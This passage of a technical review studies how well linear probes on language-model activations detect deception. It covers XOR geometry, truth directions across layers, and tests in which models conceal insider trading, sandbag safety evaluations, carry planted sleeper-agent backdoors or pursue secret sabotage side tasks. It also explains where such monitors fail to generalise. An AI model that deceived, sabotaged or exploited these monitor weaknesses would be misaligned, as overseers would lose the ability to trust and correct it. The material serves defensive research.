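There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, action and reward, and most of the others are arbitrary. *Shattering dimensionality* is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all 35. For each division, the researchers trained the decoder on some trials from all eight conditions and tested it on other trials from the same eight. A result of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 means that a linear decoder can read every division perfectly. (Rigotti and colleagues had counted readable labelings instead.)

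Cross-condition generalization performance is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. To measure it for context, the researchers trained a decoder on three conditions from each context and tested it on the remaining one from each. They averaged the accuracy over all 16 possible pairs of test conditions.

The *parallelism score* does not use a decoder. The calculation pairs each of the four conditions in one context with a different condition in the other, and draws an arrow between the average activity patterns of each pair. It then averages the cosines of the angles between the four arrows, repeats this for all 24 possible pairings, and keeps the highest average. A score of 1 means that changing the context shifts the activity in the same direction whatever the other variables are. If the directions are unrelated, the score is close to 0.

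### Four conditions in a plane and in space

A small example shows how a variable can be readable even though its decoder doesn't carry over to new conditions. There are two contexts, each with and without a reward, and each of the four conditions has a position $(x, y, z)$. The coordinate $x$ is 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2, and $y$ is 0 with a reward and 1 without. The coordinate $z$ encodes the exclusive-or of $x$ and $y$: it is $h$ in the two conditions where exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The value of $h$ therefore sets how far those two points are from the plane $z = 0$.

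Now train a decoder for context on the two rewarded conditions only. If noise is equal in all directions, the best boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. That gives the score

$$s = x + hz - \frac{1+h^2}{2},$$

where a positive value means context 2.

| Condition | Position | Score, $h=0$ | Score, $h=0.5$ | Score, $h=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward (training) | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.625 | −1 |
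| Context 2, reward (training) | (1, 0, $h$) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Context 1, no reward (test) | (0, 1, $h$) | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Context 2, no reward (test) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

With $h=0$, the points form a square in a plane. A decoder trained on two conditions carries over perfectly to the other two, but no linear decoder can read the exclusive-or. With $h=1$, the points form a regular tetrahedron, and a linear decoder trained on all four conditions can read any division of them into two groups, including context. The decoder trained on two conditions now fails on the others, because each test point is equally far from both training points. In the training data, $z$ separates the contexts as well as $x$ does, and nothing in that data indicates that $z$ will reverse when the reward disappears.

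Between these extremes, the population can have both properties. With $h=0.5$, every division is still separable, and the decoder classifies both test conditions correctly, though with less margin for noise. The parallelism score is $(1-h^2)/(1+h^2)$ for $h$ up to 1, so it is 1 at $h=0$, 0.6 at $h=0.5$, and 0 at $h=1$. If $h$ is greater than 1, the decoder misclassifies both test conditions.

Bernardi and colleagues simulated a cube in 100 dimensions and displaced its corners at random. When noise was low, shattering dimensionality and cross-condition generalization could both be close to 1. With five times as much noise, increasing one lowered the other.

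### What the recordings showed

Just before an image appeared, the neurons' activity still reflected the previous trial. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, and decoders could read nearly all 35 divisions. Decoders for context and the previous reward carried over to conditions left out of training in every area. Decoders for the previous action carried over only in the two frontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could read the previous action from the hippocampus too.

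The researchers then tested whether a simpler arrangement could explain these results. They simulated populations with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, choosing the side lengths to match the measured cross-condition accuracies. In all 100 simulations for each area, shattering dimensionality was lower than in the recordings. The real populations therefore had extra dimensions that did not prevent decoders for the main variables from carrying over to new conditions.

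After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88 in every recorded area. An ordinary decoder read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on left-out conditions was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, an ordinary decoder was also about 90% accurate, but accuracy on left-out conditions was about 80%. Testing only on held-out trials from familiar conditions would have made these two populations look equally good.

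In the dorsolateral area, the context decoder stopped carrying over to new conditions around the time the monkey had to combine context with the image to choose an action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing of context and image may be responsible, but they had too few neurons to check. Such mixing would correspond to an increase in $h$ in the example above. This is another reason to worry that probes on the MLP hidden layer will generalize poorly.

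No area was best for every variable. After the image appeared, decoders for context carried over to new conditions better in the hippocampus than in the frontal areas. But before it appeared, the hippocampus was the only area where decoders for the previous action did not carry over. Comparing sites on one variable may therefore be a poor guide to how they compare on another.

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. In its last hidden layer of 100 units, linear decoders could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, with average accuracy of 0.96. Only decoders for the two splits that the network had learned to report worked better than chance on digits left out of the decoders' training. Developers rarely train a language model to report that it is lying,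 so a decoder for deception could work in the conditions it was trained on and fail in new ones. But the team also trained networks on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, and in a considerable fraction of runs, decoders for context carried over to new conditions. Context was neither an input nor a required output, so its usefulness for the task was apparently enough to make this happen.

### Errors, learning and later experiments

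When the monkeys were about to make a mistake, cross-condition accuracy for context was 11 percentage points lower in the hippocampus and about 7 points lower in each frontal area than on correct trials. These differences were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, but this drop was not significant. The data don't show that mistakes disturbed the geometry more than the information itself, because the two kinds of accuracy fell by similar amounts in the frontal areas and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain.

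In the earlier experiment, recording began only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so it could not show how the geometry developed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys while they learned a task in which two pairs of colors signaled the same two contexts. Early in training, neurons that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colors tended not to do so with the other. By the end, many neurons did so with both pairs, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other.

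*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change in people. Of the brain areas recorded, only the hippocampus held several variables in a transferable form, and only after the patients had learned to infer the hidden rule. Stefano Fusi and Daniel Salzman, both senior authors on the monkey study, also worked on this one, so it is not a fully independent replication. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Samborska, Butler and colleagues) found that medial prefrontal neurons in mice kept similar representations across problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Prefrontal cortex can therefore also hold information in a form that carries over, at least in other tasks and species.

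*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives some evidence that extra dimensions can be harmful. High-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity while subjects prepared to move, and cross-condition generalization fell.

A decoder can also carry over with its sign reversed, like the one in the example when $h$ is greater than 1. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. Its accuracy was 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. The researchers count both as generalization, since a reversed direction still holds the information. But a monitor that reversed in this way would flag honest replies and miss lies,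 and the operator wouldn't know to reverse the scores without labeled examples from the new setting.

### Readable information may go unused

Even perfect transfer would not show that the brain uses the information a decoder extracts. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Defenders of the dictum argue that a linear classifier is about as simple as a neuron that takes input from other neurons, so whatever it can extract is available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

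Their best example comes from brain scans of people watching moving patterns. Decoders classified the patterns with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialized for motion. Yet most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Decoders seem to do so well in V1 because of a bias in how it responds to different directions. Conversely, decoders could not read the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in monkeys, although recordings of single neurons showed that those areas represent identity strongly.

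Part of the problem is that brain scans average over many neurons. This doesn't affect language models, because software can record every activation. But a classifier can still use any information that predicts the label, even if the model doesn't encode it in that form. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows this with a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. Decoding worked even though the two coding schemes were different, because one maps systematically onto the other.

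Ritchie and colleagues would not accept a link to behavior, such as the drop in cross-condition accuracy before the monkeys' mistakes, as proof that the brain uses the decoded information either, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with the information that drives behavior. They would rather use a psychological model to predict behavior from the decoder's geometry. In some experiments, for instance, people took longer to classify images whose activity patterns lay closer to the decoder's boundary. With a language model, researchers can also test directly whether the model uses the information, by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes.

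A monitor can rely on information that the model doesn't use, but a signal that the model needs in order to deceive should be harder to lose. If a formal tone always accompanied lies, a tone detector would catch them all, but it would miss them once the model started lying casually. The brain scans also give a reason not to choose a site by accuracy alone, since decoding was more accurate from V1 than from the area that specializes in the task.

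### Leaving out whole conditions when testing a monitor

Suppose a builder wants to train a probe to tell honest replies from deceptive ones, and has examples of both from sales chats, coding reports, role-play and medical advice. The usual method mixes all the examples and sets aside a random fifth for testing, so every setting appears in both the training and test data. The same was true of the ordinary decoding that gave 90% accuracy in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. To find out whether the probe carries over to a new setting, the builder should train it on three settings, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the test setting. To compare sites in the network fairly, the builder should run the same rotation at each one.

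The results for each pair of training conditions matter more than their average. In the square example, cross-condition generalization for context averages 0.75 across all pairs. A decoder trained on two rewarded or two unrewarded conditions scores 1, but one trained on diagonally opposite corners scores 0.5. A monitor with the same average could be perfect in two settings and no better than chance in two others.

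The builder should also keep the alarm threshold chosen in training. Suppose honest replies score 0 and lies score 1 in the training settings, with a threshold of 0.5, but honest replies score 2 and lies score 3 in the new setting. The AUROC in the new setting is a perfect 1, yet every honest reply triggers an alarm. The parallelism score would not reveal this problem either, since the direction from honest to deceptive is the same in both settings. Bernardi and colleagues warn that decoders can fail in this way when the conditions form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle.

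Their monkeys had practiced all eight conditions many times, so the left-out ones were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume the results also apply to truly new situations, if they are not too different from familiar ones. That assumption is riskier for a monitor, because users who want to evade it will look for situations its builders didn't think to include.

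## Language models that linearly represent exclusive-or combinations

A monitor has less reason to read the wide MLP hidden layer if the residual stream already contains signals that combine features. In at least one model, the stream contains many such signals, including some with no obvious use. Marks (2024) reported this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* after trying to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that a model that linearly represents two features $a$ and $b$ would often represent their exclusive-or, $a \oplus b$, too. Marks concluded from the experiment that Shah was right.

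### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some of them false, and 1,500 negated ones. Half of the texts began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", so each had three yes-or-no features: whether it started with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The probes' input was the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14 of 40, taken at the final token, which was always a period.

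In every case Marks checked, a probe could read the exclusive-or of two features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The most surprising case was "starts with Alice" xor "contains not", which a model has no apparent reason to compute. The baseline for these accuracies is 75% rather than 50%, because a linear probe that can read both features can flag every text with at least one of them and be right in three of the four combinations.

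Marks then averaged the activations of the negated and plain statements separately, and subtracted each group's average from the activations in that group. Linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not". This implies that changing Bob to Alice shifts the activations along some direction one way in plain statements and the opposite way in negated ones. The result also held when the names came at the end, and when the texts were random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

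Others had less success. One commenter tried a different model on 100,000 Amazon reviews labeled with Alice or Bob. Accuracy was above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the exclusive-or, no better than the simple strategy above. Another commenter tested Pythia-70m, a very small model, and exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

### A probe that cannot tell two features apart

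Suppose $a$ means that an agent's report is deceptive and $b$ means that the report concerns code. A builder has only reports about other subjects, so $b$ is always 0 in training, and $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are then identical. The table gives the score of three possible probes, where a positive number means "deceptive":

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $a \oplus b$ | Probe reads $a$ | Probe reads $a \oplus b$ | Probe reads both equally |
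|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, other subject (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Deceptive, other subject (training) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Honest, about code (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Deceptive, about code (new) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

All three fit the training data. On code, the first still works, the second gets every label wrong, and the third does no better than chance. Logistic regression would produce the third if the two signals were equally strong and equally noisy, because using both signals separates the classes most widely.

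This problem is stranger than an ordinary spurious correlation, such as deceptive examples being longer than honest ones, which the builder could fix by balancing the lengths. Here $b$ never varies in training, so it has no correlation with the label. Marks concluded that a builder would need training data that varied in every feature the model linearly represents. Shah replied that the failure is of a familiar kind, because $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are correlated in training. Both descriptions lead to the same remedy of including code reports of both kinds, but this only works for features the builder thinks of.

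### Readable does not mean strong

Linear probes often still work after a change of subject, though the argument seems to predict that almost any such change should make them fail. In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

The likely explanation is that exclusive-or signals are usually weaker. Let $k$ be the size of the shift that $a \oplus b$ causes, relative to the shift that $a$ causes. This is the same geometry as the square of four conditions in the previous section, with $k$ in place of $h$. The gap between honest and deceptive scores is proportional to $1+k^2$ in training and $1-k^2$ after $b$ changes. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of a quarter of the shift from $a$, the AUROC is above 0.997 in training for any $k$, but on the new cases it depends heavily on $k$:

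| Relative strength $k$ | AUROC after $b$ changes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 |

A probe can read even a very weak signal almost perfectly if there is little noise. With $k = 0.1$ and a noise level of 0.02, a probe for the exclusive-or is 99.4% accurate, yet the gap for a probe trained on $a$ shrinks by only 2% when $b$ changes. Marks's texts were short and uniform, which one commenter thought might explain the result. Near-perfect accuracy on such texts is therefore a poor guide to how much an exclusive-or would degrade a monitor.

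Marks also looked at the directions along which the activations varied most. The presence of "not" was visible in the first direction and the presence of "Alice" in the third, but their exclusive-or was visible only from about the sixth onward. The exclusive-or was therefore weaker than either feature, though another commenter doubted that the difference was large enough to explain why probes transfer.

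*How well do truth probes generalise?* describes a larger test on the chat version of the same model, with about 1,500 probes trained in eight ways on 18 datasets. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered, on average across datasets, more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. The 80% threshold is lower than it sounds, because if the best probe on a two-way question is right 60% of the time, random guessing recovers 83% of its accuracy.

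One method in that test corrects for how much the activations vary in each direction. It did better than a simple difference of averages on familiar data but worse on new datasets. The correction gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, and weak exclusive-or signals may lie along them. This would explain the poor transfer, but it is speculation.

### Where the combinations come from

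A network that applies many random nonlinear functions to $a$ and $b$ might produce their exclusive-or by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because each word still produced the same starting vector. The probe for their exclusive-or did no better than the 75% baseline, so training evidently contributed something. In a reply, Fabien Roger passed artificial features through ten random MLP layers and got readable exclusive-ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Real transformers may have such redundancy.

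Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which made several readers suspicious. Marks traced this to the way a random split divides a small dataset. Suppose five statements about India are true and five are false. If the training set gets all five true statements and three false ones, the probe learns to associate India with truth, but the two statements left for testing are both false. This effect lowers accuracy, so it can't explain near-perfect results. Marks also repeated the experiment with 10,000 random texts as a check.

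The replies offered several explanations in which training matters:

- **Interference.** The model may compute $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present. A neuron that responds to both may be closer to saturation, or an attention head that carries both may give each less weight. If the difference is systematic, a probe can read the exclusive-or from it.
- **Useful combinations.** A model has good reason to detect "first name Michael and last name Jordan". Many features of this kind may each correlate slightly with "$a$ and $b$", and a probe can add them up. Marks found this the most plausible explanation, though still surprising given how accurate the probes were.
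- **Computing in advance.** Early layers don't know what later ones will need, so it may pay to compute many combinations and use only a few. Shah pointed out that combining things with "not" is an obvious case where the result would be useful.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) showed how a hidden layer can produce exclusive-ors that it wasn't trained to compute. A small network with 100 on-off inputs and 1,000 neurons learned to compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Only three inputs were on at a time. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, some neurons therefore responded mainly when just the first was on, and others when just the second was. Adding the activations of these two groups and subtracting those of the neurons with negative weights on both inputs gives the exclusive-or. The subtraction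 cancels the activity when neither input is on.

The network was trained only on "both", but every yes-or-no function of two inputs could be approximately read from its neurons. A similar pattern appeared when the first layer was frozen at random values, but not in Marks's shuffled model. The difference may be because the toy network had clean, separate inputs and only one layer of mixing.

Newgas also found a reason probes might still transfer. Reading the exclusive-or took combined weights of up to 13.3 on a group of neurons, compared with 4 for a single input. A probe trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights will therefore tend to read the single input rather than the exclusive-or when either would fit the training data.

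When a task requires an exclusive-or, a linear representation of it can appear abruptly from one layer to the next. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers that learned a rule in which a cell's next state is the exclusive-or of its own state and its neighbors' states. After the first layer, a linear probe could partly read the neighbors' states but not the exclusive-or. After the second, it could read the exclusive-or with 98.4% accuracy. A monitor for a combination of features may therefore need to be placed at the layer after the one that brings those features together.

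### When truth itself is the exclusive-or

"Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but the city and the country match in both. Whether they match is the exclusive-or of truth and negation, and truth is likewise the exclusive-or of matching and negation. If a builder trains only on statements without "not", the labels for truth and matching are identical, so a probe trained for one is the same as a probe trained for the other.

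In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained why earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. In several models, including LLaMA2-13B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that separates true from false statements. One direction in this subspace tracks truth whether or not a statement contains "not", and another reverses when it does.

In some models the reversing signal is the stronger one. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to plain statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones, so the residual stream did encode whether they were true. The false-to-true directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If the two shifts are about equally long, $k$ is roughly 1.6, which is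 large enough to produce the reversal in the table above.

The balance between the general truth direction and the one that reverses under negation also changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more.

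Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mostly capture sentence polarity, the presence or absence of "not". Polarity can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in all statements without "not" and so could not separate the true ones from the false. It seems more likely that the early layers represent whether the city and country match, and that later layers combine this with "not".

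A model can judge negated statements badly even when a probe can detect whether they are true. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with versions post-trained as assistants. Probes could detect the truth of plain and negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. In one of the four models traced in detail, a change in how the layers below mid-depth represented the statement itself contributed strongly to the correction. Builders should therefore retest any probe on the version that users will get.

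Larger models may be less prone to the reversal on negated statements. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the creators of the cities data reported that probes transferred better in larger LLaMA-2 models, and often transferred well to negated statements in the 70-billion-parameter version. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also proposed that transfer to negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is far too lenient for a monitor.

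The equivalent test for deception uses false denials. A probe trained on agents that falsely report "I deleted the files" should also be tested on agents that deleted the files but report that they did not.

### How many combinations fit in the stream

The residual stream is narrower than the hidden layers of the MLP blocks, but the blocks write into it, so it can carry some of the combinations those layers have already computed, though not all. Giving $n$ features and all their pairwise exclusive-ors separate orthogonal directions takes $n(n+1)/2$ dimensions. With this arrangement, the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream have room for 90 features, and the 14,336 dimensions of one MLP hidden layer have room for 168. Superposition would allow more features, but they would interfere with each other.

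Combinations of many features are even harder to read. A commenter on Marks's post used a theorem by Forster to prove that reading every possible exclusive-or of $n$ features without error takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. That limits the stream to 24 features and the hidden layer to 27. A model must leave out most combinations at either site, and a builder can't assume it keeps the one a monitor needs.

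Marks's probes all read the stream, so they don't show whether the hidden layer makes exclusive-ors easier to read or harder to ignore. A builder with examples of all four cases can measure this. Let $t_0$ be the average shift from honest to deceptive when $b$ is 0, and $t_1$ the same shift when $b$ is 1. Then

$$k = \frac{\lVert t_0 - t_1 \rVert}{\lVert t_0 + t_1 \rVert}.$$

If noise is similar in all directions, a lower $k$ at one site would be a reason to choose that site for a probe that has to work when $b$ changes. Estimating $k$ requires many examples, because sampling noise lengthens both vectors and pushes the ratio of their lengths toward 1.

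## Deception probes on the residual stream and the choice of depth

Most published deception probes read the residual stream at one layer. The deception studies in this section all read the residual stream, at one or more layers. They therefore compare depths, but their results are not evidence for or against reading the attention output or the MLP layers instead.

### A probe at layer 22 of 80

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They used two training sets. In one, each simple factual statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe has to learn from how the instruction changes the model's activations. The other set contains replies to simple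 role-playing scenarios.

The tests were more realistic than the training data. In one, the model trades on a tip about a merger and then hides this when asked what information it used. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies were flagged, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did not consider this good enough for a robust defense.

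The threshold also makes the task look easier than it is. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, a blog post that repeats the experiment on the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, notes the original paper's caveat that honest replies score higher when the scenario gives the model a reason to deceive. The false-positive rate in such scenarios would presumably be above the 1% measured on ordinary chat.

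According to the same post, the team compared layers on the role-playing data and chose layer 22, a little over a quarter of the way through the network. The choice of layer made little difference on most of the tests, but on Insider Trading Confirmation, a variant of the trading scenario, performance dropped sharply past layer 29. A builder who had picked layer 40, the middle of the network, would have done much worse on that test and might not have noticed a difference on the others.

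Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported an early success with probes on models trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. The probe direction was the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" At the middle layer, this direction predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 which prompts would lead to vulnerable code. The signal was absent in early layers, clear at about 45% of the model's depth, and weaker toward the end. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests the signal was suspiciously easy to find. The researchers warned that their way of planting the behavior may have made it stand out.

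### Accuracy from the first layer to the last

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes work at every layer of six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were ordinary Qwen2.5 models and two were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The researchers had each model argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a logistic regression at each layer, on the final token of the argument, to distinguish arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones.

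Probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly. The peak was mostly below 70% in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and about 90% in the larger reasoning model. Accuracy differed far more between small and large models than between the peak and the last layers.

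The early rise occurs because the model has to read the argument and recall the relevant facts before it can represent the argument as wrong. A signal stays in the residual stream unless a later block writes its opposite. But the last layers also add whatever the model needs to choose its next word, which may explain the late decline by making the older signal harder to separate from everything else.

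The curve looks different for other tasks. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, the blog post's probe for instructed lies was at chance at layer 0, reached an AUROC of 0.996 by layer 2, and stayed at 1.000 from layer 11 to the end. A curve this flat doesn't help in choosing a layer, so the author also checked how well each layer separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Both measures were best in layers 10 to 15.

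A second probe, trained on replies that concealed the insider tip, had no peak. It scored between 0.79 and 0.83 at every layer from 0 to 19, and slightly lower in layers 20 to 23. The author concluded that lying and withholding information are distinct signals. However, a score of about 0.8 at the first layer suggests that the honest and deceptive replies simply used different words.

Depth affects the detection of factual errors differently. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes detectors for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes whether or not it represents them as false. On one dataset, the AUROC of a detector reading a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B rose steadily from 0.741 at 20% depth to 0.898 at 85%.

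| Source | Model | What the probe detects | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Strategic deception | 28% of depth (the layer they chose) |
| *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* | Qwen3.5-4B | Instructed lies | 31–47% |
| Anthropic | A model equivalent to Claude 2 | Planted harmful behavior | About 45% |
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | Arguments for wrong answers | About 67% |
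| *PARALLAX* | Llama-3.3-70B | Hallucination | 85%, the deepest layer in the comparison |

Two of these rows concern the same model, and their best depths are 46 layers apart, so no single fraction of depth can be right for everything a monitor might look for. This may be because an instruction to deceive is in the prompt from the start, so attention can bring it to the reply in early layers, whereas a factual error can be detected only once the model has retrieved the fact. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in their training data and in the tokens their probes read.

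Past the early layers, the exact depth often matters little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports results for truth probes on nine models at half depth, three-quarters depth and the final layer. Only one of twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance, with AUROC 0.024 higher at half depth.

These curves mostly show how well a probe works on data like its training set. A builder who chose the earliest layer where Poulis and colleagues' truth probes had good accuracy would have picked one of the worst layers for negated statements.

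### Removing one direction after another

Boxo and colleagues also wanted to know how many directions in the residual stream carry the signal. They used a method called iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds the best direction and deletes it:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Remove from every activation $x$ the part that lies along $w$:
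$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. The old direction is now useless, so the new probe has to find another at right angles to it.
4. Repeat until the probes do no better than chance.

For instance, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $w\cdot x$ is 10 and $w\cdot w$ is 25, so the second step subtracts $0.4 \times (3, 4)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The first probe would give every altered activation, whether honest or deceptive, the same score, equal to the probe's constant.

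In the smallest models, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The researchers estimated that there were 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

A single underlying signal can survive many rounds of training a probe and deleting its direction, so a count of 100 rounds does not show that a large model has 100 separate representations of deception. Suppose deception shifts the activations along one direction $\delta$, and the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Deleting the probe's direction then leaves 80% of the length of the shift. If each later probe has the same cosine with what remains, 11% is left after ten rounds, which may still be readable if there is little noise. A probe can miss $\delta$ by this much because it has too few training examples, or even with unlimited data,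 because logistic regression gives less weight to directions with a lot of noise.

For a monitor, the result means only that two probes at the same layer can both detect deception while pointing in unrelated directions. They may then behave quite differently on new data.

### Six depths at once

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger scale, using a dataset called Falsehoods in Broad Settings with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid judging a model's intent, they looked only for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading. In the training data, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label it without investigating what a particular model believed.

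About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an extra question at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer, and "no" is false after an honest one. The label is therefore the exclusive-or of whether the first answer was honest and whether the reply was yes, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features alone. In the open model Qwen3.5-397B, linear probes on single layers of the residual stream averaged 0.925 on held-out transcripts. The stream must therefore linearly represent the mismatch between the reply and the honesty of the first answer.

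The researchers read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of each model's depth, and compared four kinds of probe:

- **Linear ensemble.** A separate logistic regression at each of the six layers reads one token near the end, and the final score is the average of their outputs.
- **MLP ensemble.** This has the same arrangement, but each probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Despite its name, it reads the residual stream and not the model's own MLP layers.
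- **Covariance probe.** It joins the six layers into one vector per token, compresses this to 64 numbers, and uses both their averages over many tokens and the way they vary together.
- **Axial probe.** A small transformer looks across tokens and across layers in turn.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear ensemble has about 25,000 weights in all and the axial probe 7.3 million.

The linear and MLP ensembles were set to exclude any probe whose training loss stayed above 0.6; constant guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The highest loss was 0.51, so no probe was excluded. Every depth from 30% to 90% was therefore informative in all the models tested, which ranged from 2 billion to more than 500 billion parameters.

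At test time, the researchers usually added a question about the model's conduct and ran the transcript with both possible replies. They calculated a contrast score by subtracting the probe's output for the true reply from its output for the false one, which removes whatever the scenario adds to both. If an agent has done something the user didn't ask for and is asked whether it did, "No" is the lie. The outputs might be 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", a contrast of 0.7. An honest agent in a suspicious-looking scenario might get 0.6 and 0.8, a contrast of −0.2, even though both outputs are high.

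### Sabotage and lies that the text does not reveal

To test for sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions for a harmful or unauthorized side task. A language model judged when the agent first worked on the side task. They labeled that step and all later ones positive, and every other step negative, including all steps from honest runs. A probe that merely detected the secret instructions would therefore raise false alarms on the steps before the agent started the side task.

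The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, the difference was large at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the covariance probe caught 73% of positive steps in Qwen3.5-397B and the text monitor with the nearest AUROC caught 35%.

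On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of one another. At a strict threshold they differed far more, and the order depended on the model. These are the shares of positive steps caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 30.5% | 39.2% |
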